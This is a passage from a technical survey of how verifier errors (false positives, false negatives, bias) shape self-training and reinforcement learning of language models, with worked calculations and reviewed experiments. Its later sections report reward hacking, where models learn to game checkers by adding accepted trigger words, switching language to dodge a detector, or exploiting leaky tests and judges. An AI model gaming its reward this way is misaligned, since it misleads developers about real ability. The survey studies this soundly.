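The kind of wrong program matters too. In a related comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained on 1,300 programs that passed at least half of the tests but not all, so every program was wrong. The model still gained 2.1 points. When the wrong programs only had to have valid syntax, accuracy did not change, but coverage with eight samples fell by 3.2 points. Training on nearly correct false positives can evidently still improve a model, so two verifiers with the same precision may produce training sets of different value.

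Another experiment by the same team used a real verifier with low precision. Qwen3-14B wrote complete video games from short descriptions, and a strict check accepted a game if a game engine could start it without an error. One round of training on 67 games that passed raised the share of working games from 8.8% to 13.6% on types of game absent from the training data. A more lenient check, which ignored faults in the scripts, accepted 887 of 888 games. Of the 67 of these used for training, 54 did not work, and the new model did no better than the old one. Training on only eight working games did better than training on this larger set, raising the share to 11.3%.

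### Cleaner examples or more of them

A stricter check usually gives cleaner data but less of it. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) analysed this trade-off for linear regression, where each answer is a number. Their verifier accepts any answer within a set tolerance of the true value. The model has no false-positive rate, and the developer chooses only the tolerance.

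The procedure starts with a regression that has d coefficients and is fitted to n real examples. Its typical prediction error is about √(d/n). The model answers m new questions, with random noise added to each answer, much as sampling at a higher temperature varies a language model's answers. The developer keeps the accepted answers and refits all or only some of the coefficients.

Without a verifier, the refitted model inherits the original model's error and adds some from the noise, so no number of self-generated examples can help. A verifier makes the noise useful. Suppose the model predicts 10 and the truth is 11. Noise scatters the answers around 10, and the verifier keeps those close to 11, so training on them moves the new fit toward the truth. If there is too little noise for any answer to get near 11, the verifier accepts only answers to questions on which the model was already accurate,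 and the model learns little from those.

Sheen and Zhou distinguish four regimes by the relative sizes of the tolerance, the noise and the original model's error. The table describes what happens to the inherited part of the squared error when the developer refits all coefficients.

| Regime | Effect on the inherited error |
|---|---|
| Loose check: tolerance above the model's error | shrinks by about (tolerance/noise)⁴ if the tolerance is below the noise; otherwise little change |
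| Tight check, strong noise: tolerance below the model's error, noise above it | shrinks by about (tolerance/noise)⁴ |
| Tight check, weaker noise: tolerance below the noise, noise below the model's error | shrinks by the same factor, but fewer and less varied questions survive |
| Very little noise: noise below the tolerance, tolerance below the model's error | almost none |

In the second regime, halving the tolerance reduces the inherited error about sixteenfold but also halves the number of accepted examples. If the developer refits all coefficients, the tradeoff is worthwhile as long as enough examples remain, because each accepted answer is more accurate.

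The trade-off is harsher if the developer refits only some coefficients, as when fine-tuning updates a small part of a large model. The frozen coefficients keep their errors, which act like extra noise in every accepted example. A stricter check leaves fewer examples to average out this noise, so one part of the error grows in inverse proportion to the tolerance. Total error falls and then rises as the check gets stricter. In the second regime, the part of the error from random variation is smallest at a tolerance of roughly √((d − s)/n), where s is the number of refitted coefficients.

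Sheen and Zhou tested the predictions on the task of rating how similar two sentences are on a scale from 0 to 5. They kept a small language model fixed and refitted only the regression on top of it, using only generated scores within a set tolerance of human ones. With 32,000 generated scores, an intermediate tolerance gave the lowest test error whether they refitted all 762 coefficients or half of them. When they fixed the number of accepted scores at 3,048, a tight tolerance with moderate noise worked best. Strict tolerances therefore did worse mainly because they left fewer examples. Disagreement among the human raters may also have contributed, since it would make the strictest matches less meaningful.

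Extra sampling can make up for a strict check, but only if the check is precise. In Zhou and colleagues' programming experiment, drawing four times as many samples per problem added 1.6 points when programs had to pass every test, but nothing measurable when passing some of the tests was enough. Requiring programs to pass every test gave better results with 8 samples per problem than the weaker requirement did with 32.

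### What false rejections cost

If correct outputs are plentiful, rejecting some of them barely affects filtered training. Zhou and colleagues hid three quarters of the correct programs for every problem while keeping the number of training examples the same. Accuracy changed by −0.03 points, with an interval from −0.74 to +0.63. When false positives made up a quarter of the training set, accuracy fell by 1.58 points.

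That experiment hid the same proportion of correct programs on every problem. Real false negatives are more common on hard problems. In a study mentioned earlier, the TPR was 0.51 on the hardest quarter of problems. Suppose the generator solves a hard problem on 10% of attempts and the developer draws eight samples. With a TPR of 1, the chance of accepting at least one correct solution is 57%. With a TPR of 0.51, it is 34%, and the developer needs about 16 samples to reach 57%. If the checker always rejects correct answers to a problem, that problem drops out of the training set unless a wrong solution passes.

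Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, found that such losses are common with a widely used rule-based checker for mathematics. They collected 226,000 answers that it had rejected and had two language models rejudge them. Both models considered 38.5% of the answers correct, and a manual check of 200 of these confirmed 199. This percentage is a share of rejected answers, not of correct answers, so it is not the same as 1 − TPR. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary words in the answer or the key, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

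The same checker then supplied rewards for reinforcement learning on hard questions, with eight attempts per question. Early in training, it marked all eight attempts wrong on 50% of the questions, while the language models labeled all eight wrong on 35%. When every attempt at a question receives the same reward, subtracting the average reward leaves zero for each attempt, and the model learns nothing from that question. The checker's false negatives therefore removed about 15% of the questions from training.

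Xu and colleagues' remedy was TinyV, which uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model to review answers that the rules reject. The table compares Qwen2.5-7B trained with and without TinyV.

| Accuracy (%) | Rules only | Rules and TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64 | 68.68 |
| MATH | 72.40 | 73.40 |
| AMC | 44.58 | 43.37 |
| Olympiad problems | 31.65 | 32.40 |
| Average | 51.82 | 54.46 |

About 95% of the gain in the average comes from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from questions whose answers are hard to check. They also chose training questions where the rules were known to reject correct answers, so an ordinary training set would probably benefit less. Repairing false negatives helped most on the kinds of question the checker had excluded. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved by a similar amount.

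False negatives may also do more damage in reinforcement learning than in filtered training, because most reinforcement learning methods train the model away from rejected outputs. When Zhou and colleagues switched from filtering to such a method, false negatives produced stronger training updates than false positives at the same Youden index J and pushed the model away from correct programs.

The final effect on accuracy is less clear. Gupta and Joshi report a reinforcement learning study in which both kinds of error reduced J to 0.3. The model reached 16.0% accuracy when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% for clean rewards. False negatives again did less harm than false positives, but accuracy was still 4.8 percentage points lower than with clean rewards.

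### Weighting instead of filtering

A developer can also use the verdict to weight samples, keeping the rejected ones but counting them less. For an imitator and a yes/no verifier, this is worse than filtering whenever J is positive, because rejected samples are less often correct than accepted ones. The earlier table of β values shows how much accuracy is lost, since a KL penalty works as a soft weight. If accepted samples count 2.7 times as much as rejected ones, the target accuracy in the running example is 0.35, compared with 0.69 under filtering.

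Weighting becomes more attractive when the developer uses the samples to vote on an answer and then trains on the solutions that reach it. In a constructed example with 12 solutions to one question, an accepted solution counts as 1.5 votes and a rejected one as 1.

| Final answer | Solutions | Accepted | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | 4 | 2 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 18 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
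| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Filtering with this verifier lowers the share of correct solutions from 33% to 29%, because only two of the seven solutions it accepts are correct. A vote among the accepted solutions would choose the answer 18, and a plain vote over all 12 solutions would tie between the answers 15 and 12. The weighted vote chooses 12, the correct answer, so the developer can train on the four solutions with that answer.

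The verifier can help here despite its low precision because most of its false positives go to answers with too few votes to win. It only has to favour the correct answer over its closest rival. The weight must stay modest, because if an accepted solution counted for more than two votes, the verifier's systematic bias towards 18 would decide the result. Voting also requires answers that a script can compare, which rules it out for most essays and many programs.

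*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) combines voting and filtering for reinforcement learning without an answer key. When the most common answer has only a small share of the votes, the model checks the leading candidates itself, and the best one that passes becomes the training label. If none passes, the method skips the question. Skipping it avoids training on an answer that is probably wrong, but drops some of the hard questions on which a verifier is most likely to have rejected a correct answer.

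## Repeating the loop: how errors accumulate or die out

After training on accepted samples, a developer can sample from the improved model, filter the outputs with the same verifier and train again. Each round helps only if TPR exceeds FPR on the current model's outputs. Whether that stays true depends on the kind of errors the verifier makes as well as their initial rates.

### Three outcomes from the same error rates

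The table shows how the running example can end in three very different ways, depending on the verifier. All three verifiers start with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1. The generator starts with a base rate of 0.2, and each new model imitates the accepted outputs perfectly. The calculation is an illustration, not a published result.

- With random errors, the verifier draws a fresh verdict for every output.
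- A deterministic verifier always gives the same output the same verdict.
- A mixed verifier always accepts a particular tenth of the wrong outputs and never accepts the rest, but accepts correct outputs 90% of the time at random.

| Rounds of training | Random errors | Deterministic | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
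| 5 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.23 |

In every case, a round multiplies the odds of a correct output by the current likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × TPR/FPR

With random errors, the ratio of TPR to FPR stays at 9, so each round multiplies the odds of a correct output by 9, from 1:4 to 9:4, 81:4 and 729:4. With the deterministic verifier, the odds improve only in the first round, because everything the new model produces has already passed. On those outputs TPR and FPR are both 1, so J is zero.

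The mixed verifier is worse because, after one round, the only wrong outputs left are the ones it always accepts, so its FPR on the new model's outputs is 1. Its TPR is still 0.9, so J has fallen from 0.8 to −0.1, and each further round multiplies the odds of a correct output by 0.9. Accuracy drops below its starting value after 22 rounds and continues towards zero.

More generally, if the verifier accepts a certain kind of output with probability a, then k rounds multiply that kind's share by a^k, before rescaling the shares to sum to 1. The kind that the verifier accepts most reliably eventually makes up nearly all the outputs, however rare it was at first. Suppose one in a thousand wrong outputs always passes, and the other wrong outputs each have a 10% chance of passing each round. Accuracy rises to 0.99 within four rounds, then falls to 0.97 by round 20 and 0.56 by round 50.

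The acceptance rate doesn't reveal the decline, because it rises over the rounds. The mixed verifier accepts 26% of the original generator's outputs, 93% of the first new model's and 98% after 20 rounds. Labelling a small sample of outputs would expose the problem immediately. Among 100 outputs from the first new model, about 31 would be wrong, and the verifier would accept all of them. If its errors were random, it would accept about three of them.

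#### Why a deterministic check can keep helping

Many practical verifiers, including most unit tests and answer checkers, are deterministic, yet repeated rounds with them can keep improving a model because real training doesn't imitate the accepted set perfectly. The new model still produces outputs that fail, and it solves some problems for which the old model had no accepted output.

Zhou and colleagues saw this when they continued their video-game experiment. The share of working games rose from 13.6% after the first round to 30.9% after the second and 42.2% after the third. Three repetitions with different random seeds gave similar results. The number of working games available for training grew from 67 to 123 and then 186, and these games covered 48, then 77, then 101 of the 111 training tasks.

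The later games were also better training data. When Zhou and colleagues trained on the same number of games as in round one, but from a later model, the share of working games reached 22.4% instead of 13.6%. Their programming experiment gained 2.6 points from a second round. In both experiments, however, passing the check was also the measure of success, so the results show that gains can build up over rounds but not what hidden false positives do.

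### Reinforcement learning and the sign of J

Reinforcement learning updates the model in many small steps instead of a few large rounds. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse how random verifier errors affect GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO samples a group of outputs for each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

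The simplest version of their model has one kind of correct output and one kind of wrong output. As before, the average rewards of the two kinds differ by J, and dividing by the standard deviation σ turns this gap into J/σ. The update changes the log-odds of a correct output by an amount proportional to J/σ times p·(1 − p), where p is the model's current accuracy on the problem. Converting log-odds back into a probability brings in a second factor of p·(1 − p), so

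rate of change of p = η·(J/σ)·p²·(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so J alone decides the direction. If J is above zero, accuracy rises towards 1, and if J is below zero, it falls towards 0. At exactly zero the average update vanishes. Rad and colleagues call this change at J = 0 a phase transition.

The same condition applies to repeated filtering, but filtering and GRPO work at different speeds. When verifier errors are random, each round of filtering multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, however accurate the model already is, while GRPO slows down on problems the model almost always solves or almost always fails.

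In this model, verifier errors change how fast training goes but not where it ends, as long as J stays positive. In the running example, σ is √(0.26 × 0.74), or 0.44, so J/σ is 1.8. A perfect verifier would give 2.5, so training starts about 73% as fast as it would with a perfect verifier.

Rad and colleagues extend the model to many kinds of correct and wrong output. The correct solution that is most common at the start gradually displaces the other correct ones, while the remaining wrong outputs spread evenly across the wrong kinds. Training therefore reduces the variety of correct solutions even with a perfect verifier.

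#### The experiments with injected errors

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with unit tests. They randomly flipped the test results with fixed probabilities, sampled eight attempts per problem and trained for 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 validation problems.

| J | FPR | Share of correct outputs rejected | Accuracy after training |
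|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The observed boundary matches the theoretical prediction. At a J of only −0.1, the model lost nearly all of its ability, although verifier errors may not be the only cause. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer answers, some of which exceeded the length limit and received no reward even if they were correct. That would have lowered J further. The runs were too short to show whether models trained with noisy rewards eventually catch up with the one trained on clean rewards.

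#### False positives against false negatives at equal J

Gupta and Joshi cite the comparison between the two rows with J = 0.3, in which false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues cite their analysis of late training in support, but it suggests that false negatives do more harm. It predicts that the share of wrong outputs eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² (where t is training time) if the verifier never rejects a correct output, and only as 1/t if it sometimes does.

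Their formula for training speed explains this better. At equal J, training is faster when σ is smaller. For one setting with only false negatives and another with only false positives, algebra shows that σ is smaller with false negatives when accuracy is below 50% and smaller with false positives when it is above. At 12.8% accuracy, the formula predicts that training is initially 2.3 times as fast with false negatives as with false positives.

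The formula is still only a rough guide for this experiment. It predicts that the false-negative setting would improve about as fast at first as the setting with J = 0.7, but the J = 0.7 setting did much better. The small groups may be the reason. On a problem with a 12.8% solve rate, a verifier that rejects 70% of correct outputs would give no reward to any of eight attempts 73% of the time, and a group with no rewards provides no training signal.

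Other experiments give mixed results on which kind of error does more harm. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters by GRPO, and it averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks with clean rewards. Rejecting 10% of correct outputs lowered this to 47.8%, and accepting 10% of wrong ones lowered it to 46.8%. Zhou and colleagues also ran GRPO with each kind of error at a rate of 25%. Accuracy on new problems was 1.9 points lower with false negatives than with false positives, but the interval runs from 5.1 points lower to 1.0 higher, so the difference may be due to chance. With clean rewards, their model succeeded on about 70% of its training attempts, in the range where the formula predicts that false negatives do more harm.

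#### What a KL penalty changes

Rad and colleagues show that a KL penalty for moving away from the original model keeps accuracy from reaching either 0% or 100%. Accuracy ends above its original level if J is positive, returns to that level if J is zero, and ends below it if J is negative.

The penalised objective from the previous section gives a simple version of this result. With random errors, its best distribution multiplies the original odds of a correct output by e^(J/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. In the running example with β = 0.2, the factor is e⁴, or about 55, and accuracy rises from 0.20 to 0.93. The deterministic verifier reached only 0.68 at the same β. If J were −0.1, accuracy would fall to 0.13, and a stronger penalty would reduce that loss but couldn't turn it into a gain.

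Rad and colleagues keep TPR and FPR fixed in their experiments but note that both may drift as the model changes. Real errors may also behave differently from the injected ones. Egashira and colleagues found that systematic false positives could make training stall or collapse, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that natural false positives mostly persisted without growing.

### Where a biased verifier leads

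When answers are numbers, a verifier can be biased toward answers that are slightly too high or too low. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this case using linear regression. The verifier has its own estimate of the coefficients and accepts any generated answer within a set distance of that estimate's prediction. The developer refits the model to the accepted answers, generates new ones with fresh noise, and repeats.

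#### One round

For a single coefficient, and in units of the noise variance, the original model's expected squared error is 1/μ², where μ² grows in proportion to the number of real examples. After one round it is approximately

m₂/n₁ + m₁² + (m₁·m₃ + m₂²)/μ²

Here n₁ is the number of accepted examples, and m₂ is the factor, between 0 and 1, by which filtering shrinks the random error inherited from the original fit. The terms m₁ and m₃ come from the verifier's bias and are zero if it has none. An unbiased verifier helps whenever enough examples pass, because the error approaches m₂²/μ², which is below 1/μ². A biased verifier helps only if the reduction in random error outweighs the bias it adds.

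The term m₁² doesn't shrink as the amount of real data grows, so less bias is acceptable when the starting model is better. With 100 times as much real data, the largest acceptable bias is about a tenth as large. A verifier that improves a weak model may therefore make a strong one worse.

#### Many rounds

Yi and colleagues prove that repeated rounds move the model to the verifier's estimate, provided the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change the final result. Ignoring random error, each round shrinks the model's distance from the verifier's estimate by some factor.

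For example, suppose the true answer is 10, the verifier's estimate is 10.5, and each round halves the distance between the model's answer and 10.5. The table shows the model's error for three starting answers.

| Starting answer | Initial error | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
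| 9.8 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The model that starts at 12 improves and levels off. The one that starts at 9 passes close to the truth as it moves toward the verifier's estimate, so the developer would get the best result by stopping after two rounds. The model that starts at 9.8 improves slightly after one round but ends up worse than it began, which Yi and colleagues count as collapse.

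Their simulations behaved as predicted. Over 60 rounds, a biased verifier pulled the regression to its own estimate, and a stricter one did so faster. They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds, each time on the 10% of its outputs that a second network scored as most realistic. They measured image quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. The best retrained model reached 21.2, versus 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed, and without a verifier the images degraded badly.

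In a third experiment, a language model with 135 million parameters wrote news summaries and trained for 15 rounds on the one-eighth that shared the most words with professional ones. Its scores rose and then levelled off, while training on unfiltered summaries brought no lasting gain.

Sheen and Zhou analyse a verifier that accepts answers within some tolerance of the true answer. The model then moves towards the truth. The error inherited from the original fit shrinks by a constant factor each round if the tolerance is small compared with the noise in the generated answers, but it can't shrink quickly if the tolerance is large.

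These regression verifiers are deterministic, but progress continues after the first round, unlike in the running example. The refitted model generates answers by adding fresh noise to a new predicted average, rather than by copying the accepted answers. Some new answers therefore fall outside the accepted range again, and the next round can move the average further.

### Filtering out the model's own text

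A related loop arises when developers collect training text from a source, such as the web, that contains their earlier model's output. *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) includes a classifier meant to keep the real text and discard the synthetic text. Its error rates play the same role as a verifier's, with "real" in place of "correct".

The precision formula therefore gives the real share after filtering if we replace the base rate with α, the original real share. At the running example's rates, filtering raises the real share from 0.2 to 0.69.

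Their model of language is very simple. It estimates the probability of each next word by counting how often that word occurs in the training data. Without a filter, the expected squared error after a round with n samples is

c/n + (1 − 1/n)·(1 − α)²·(previous error)

where c depends only on the true probabilities. The first term is new sampling error and the second is error inherited from the previous model. Filtering replaces α with the higher real share and n with the smaller number of samples kept. It therefore reduces inherited error but increases sampling error.

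With the rates above, the inherited part of the error is 64% of the previous error without the filter and 9% with it. Suppose the first model was trained on 100 real samples and the next round has 100,000 mixed samples available. The error then falls to about 10% of its original value with the filter and 64% without it.

But if every round, including the first, starts with only 1,000 samples, the filter makes the error worse. The error settles at about 4.3 times its initial value with the filter and 2.8 times without it. The filter keeps only about 260 samples per round, and the synthetic samples it discards contain some information from the real data of earlier rounds.

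Such a classifier also becomes less useful as the model improves. No classifier's J can exceed the total variation distance between real and generated text, which is the largest difference in any event's probability under the two distributions. As the model approaches the real distribution, this distance and J both approach zero.

Bakshi and Chakraborty also prove that retraining cannot beat the best use of the original data if the new data contain no further information about the true distribution. A verifier's verdicts can supply that information, so the result does not rule out self-training. An answer key or a human reader has information that the generator lacks, and each accepted sample adds a little of it to the new data.

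### Errors that training never reaches

A verifier may also be unable to judge certain questions. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) study a system in which a cheap model answers first and a stronger model replaces the answers that the verifier rejects. The developer trains the cheap model on these replacements. The stronger model never corrects wrong answers that the verifier accepts, so Rajput and colleagues predict that the error rate users see will level off near the initial error rate times the FPR, or somewhat lower if the training also helps with other questions.

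In a simulated classification task, their verifier accepted every answer on 70% of the inputs and was nearly always right on the rest. The table gives the share of delivered answers that were wrong after eight rounds.

| Training data | Wrong answers delivered |
|---|---|
| None (model left unchanged) | 33% |
| Replacements and accepted answers | 30% |
| Replacements only | 25% |
| All inputs, perfect verifier | 0% |

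An estimate based on the verifier's verdicts put the error at about 4.6% in the first three cases. Training on accepted answers slowed improvement but didn't reverse it. On the inputs it couldn't judge, the verifier accepted right and wrong answers equally often, so J was zero there and filtering favoured neither. The mixed verifier in the running example does more damage because it always accepts certain wrong answers but sometimes rejects correct answers to the same problem.

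Rajput and colleagues could not test the predicted floor on real language models, because training on the replacements made their small models worse. They did find that when GPT-4o-mini checked grade-school mathematics, its FPR rose from 0.12 for a generator with half a billion parameters to 0.55 for one with 14 billion. If the TPR were 0.9 for both, the likelihood ratio would fall from 7.5 to 1.6. A loop that improved its generator by a similar amount would therefore gain less and less from the same verifier.

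### How the assumptions differ

| Analysis | Verifier's errors | What each round adds | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | random, at fixed rates | new verdicts | correct outputs take over if J is positive |
| Yi and colleagues | a fixed bias | new verdicts and fresh noise | the verifier's own estimate |
| Sheen and Zhou | none beyond a set tolerance | new verdicts and fresh noise | close to the truth if the tolerance is tight |
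| Bakshi and Chakraborty | random, at given rates | real data | the truth, if the real share stays above zero and samples keep growing |
| Rajput and colleagues | accepts everything on some questions | a stronger model's answers | an error floor |

The optimistic results depend on a source of new information that is right on average. A verifier with random errors can be such a source, because a wrong output that it accepts once will probably fail the next check. If the verifier has a fixed bias, it repeats the same mistake in every round, so more rounds make the model agree more closely with the verifier.

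#### Mixing in real data

Adding known correct examples to every training set can stop the decline in the mixed case. Suppose they make up a share m of the set and the model imitates the whole set. Once the only remaining wrong outputs are those that always pass, each round gives

new accuracy = m + (1 − m)·(precision of the accepted outputs)

With the mixed verifier, accuracy now settles at the smaller of m/(1 − TPR) and 1, where m is the share of real examples, instead of falling to zero. With a TPR of 0.9, a 5% share holds accuracy at 0.5, and a share of 10% or more eventually brings it to 1. The real examples must offset the correct outputs that the verifier rejects each round. With the deterministic verifier, which rejects nothing the new model produces, any constant share of real examples slowly removes the remaining errors.

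This calculation assumes that the developer has real solutions to the same problems, which may not be true. If the real examples cover other problems, they help only as far as the model generalises from them. Zhou and colleagues kept all 111 original games in every training set, where they made up 62% of the games in the first round and 37% in the third. They also restarted training from the base model each round. Their steady gains therefore don't show that a model can safely train on its own accepted outputs alone.

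#### Changing the verifier

A new verifier helps if it rejects wrong outputs that the old one always accepted. After one round in the mixed case, the odds of a correct output are 9:4, an accuracy of 0.69. Another round with the old verifier, or with a new one that has the same weakness, lowers accuracy to 0.67. A new verifier that accepts 90% of the correct outputs and half of the wrong ones raises it to 0.80. If it accepts only a tenth of the wrong ones, accuracy reaches 0.95, as with random errors.

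Rajput and colleagues found a similar effect in their simulation. When they used four verifiers with unrelated blind regions and rejected any answer that at least one verifier rejected, the final error fell from 25% to 14%. Checking a random 40% of answers against the truth lowered it only to 22%, because many of those checks were on inputs that the verifier already judged well.

Some developers retrain the verifier alongside the generator. *SAPO* (2026), which does this for small reasoning models, found the fewest disagreements between the two when both came from the same round of training. Pairing an older verifier with a newer generator, or the reverse, produced more disagreements. But two models trained together may agree because they learned the same mistakes, so checking whether an updated verifier has a higher J on the current generator's outputs requires labels from outside the loop.

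## What repeated training does with real verifiers

The calculations in the previous section predict that random verifier errors only slow training as long as J is positive, while recurring errors can stall or reverse it. Experiments broadly agree with both predictions, although most used reinforcement learning rather than repeated filtering. Models differ widely in how much error they tolerate, however, and on some benchmarks scores rise under almost any reward.

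### Random flips

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, with four attempts at each. They reversed the rewards for all four attempts on a random share of the problems, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers 0. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85% with correct rewards, and to a peak of 72.02% with 40% of problems reversed. Training failed with 50% reversed, where J is zero.

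However, a bad verifier could do little damage in this experiment. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded the model for using 40 stock phrases typical of careful reasoning. Accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the solutions grew so long that many hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Rewarding correct answers instead of phrases therefore added less than 6 points at the peak, out of a total gain of about 70, and reversing 40% of the correctness rewards lost nearly 4 of those 6 points.

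Other models tolerate less noise. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4 and theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to weaker reasoning ability. A weak model also has more wrong answers among its rewarded attempts. With 30% of rewards reversed, 70% of the rewarded attempts are correct if the model is right half the time, but only 21% are correct if it is right a tenth of the time. The theory describes average updates over a long run, and a real run with few correct attempts may go wrong before the updates average out.

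The harm from verifier errors also depends on whether attempts at the same question share an error. Lv and colleagues expected flipping individual rewards to do little harm, so they reversed the rewards for whole questions. But in an experiment reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, Plesner and colleagues found that individual flips did more harm than reversing whole groups, where a group is all the attempts at one question. Reversing up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of a clean run, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is probably because the model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all earn the same reward. If all eight attempts at a question are wrong, reversing the whole group does no harm, whereas flipping a single reward makes one wrong answer look better than the other seven.

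The training setup also affects how much verifier errors reduce accuracy. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which independent flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty but no clipping, a common limit on how far one update can move the model. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. Noise can also damage abilities that the training did not target. In another study they review, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on a set of school science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after training with uncorrected verifier errors.

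### Injected systematic errors

Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on the decimal sums described earlier, with one injected error at a time. They never repeated a problem, so memorised answers could not affect the results.

Systematic false negatives only delayed learning, even when the verifier rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo kept using English but inserted repetitive words that misled the detector. Accuracy rose once the models got around the rule.

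False positives did more harm. When the verifier accepted answers close to the true sum, its FPR rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every attempt earned the same reward, and accuracy stopped improving. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range by allowing errors in only one direction. This lowered the initial FPR but also reduced final accuracy, especially for OLMo. A symmetric range is still centred on the true sum, while a one-sided range pulls the model towards answers that are too high or too low, much like the biased verifiers in the regression studies.

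The most severe case was a verifier that accepted any output containing a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3% with one such word and fell to 0.6% with another, compared with a final accuracy of 85.6% for an exact verifier. The models had learned the whole style of answering that went with each word, rather than just adding the word to their usual solutions. For the first word, that style was an ordinary worked solution with the word in front, while for the second it was a format in which the models stated a result without really calculating it.

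Egashira and colleagues therefore measured how outputs with a given trigger compare with other attempts at the same question, using the exact verifier. They call the average difference, after the usual group normalisation, the conditional advantage. It is positive if outputs with the trigger are right more often than the rest. Repeating the experiment with many different three-token triggers gave this pattern:

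| | Trigger goes with better answers | Trigger goes with worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common before training | accuracy levels off | accuracy collapses |
| Rare before training | trigger spreads, accuracy levels off | trigger usually fades, little effect |

The result in the last cell differs from the calculation in the previous section, where an error that always passes eventually takes over, however rare it is at first. A real run draws a limited number of samples. Egashira and colleagues drew 256 per step, so a trigger found in one in 10,000 outputs would appear about once every 40 steps. By the time it has appeared a few times, the model may have learned to solve the problems, and a trigger gives no advantage to an output that would pass without it.

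The verifier also has to accept the trigger reliably for models to learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi report that the models did not exploit a word that the verifier accepted only half the time. The verifier's initial error rate does not measure any of these properties, and it can be very low before a total collapse.

### Exploits in working judges and checkers

Verifiers that nobody has tampered with can fail in the same way. The table shows cases from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

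| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 94% of outputs turned into a stock opening phrase |
| Language-model judge with yes/no verdicts, MATH | 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers, within about 170 steps |
| Logic checker that tested only the predicted labels | models listed the labels instead of finding the rule; reward and true performance separated from about step 250 |
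| Fine-tuned verifier that writes out its reasoning | reward and true accuracy separated near step 450 |
| Process reward model used as the only reward | a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 71% to 31% on GSM8K |

In the second row, five runs with the same model, judge and data did not collapse. Whether a model finds an exploit depends partly on luck, so one good run is weak evidence that a verifier is safe.

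Deterministic rules can fail as verifiers too. The logic checker worked exactly as written, but it tested an easier task than the developers intended.

### Leaky unit tests

Ordinary unit tests accept wrong programs too, and these errors recur on every attempt. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, published in July 2026, measured how they affect training. Its main analysis was preregistered, with the hypotheses and criteria fixed before data collection.

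The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, and five used only the much larger set of extra tests from MBPP+. Everything else was the same. All ten runs were then scored with the extra tests on 292 held-out tasks.

Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, but on the held-out tasks, the models trained on the better tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The preregistered limit for calling the leak harmless was 1.5 points. That limit is generous because both groups improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP tasks and about 1.6 points on HumanEval tasks. A loss near the top of the interval would be about a third of the gain.

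The evidence that the exploit did not grow is stronger. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, though fewer than half of these programs had a real bug. Two other small models, from the DeepSeek-Coder and Llama families, also showed no growth, either in their original runs or in new, longer runs of 800 steps. The longer runs were sensitive enough to show a modest rise for DeepSeek-Coder, but probably not a rise of about four points for Llama.

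#### Why this fits with the cases of collapse

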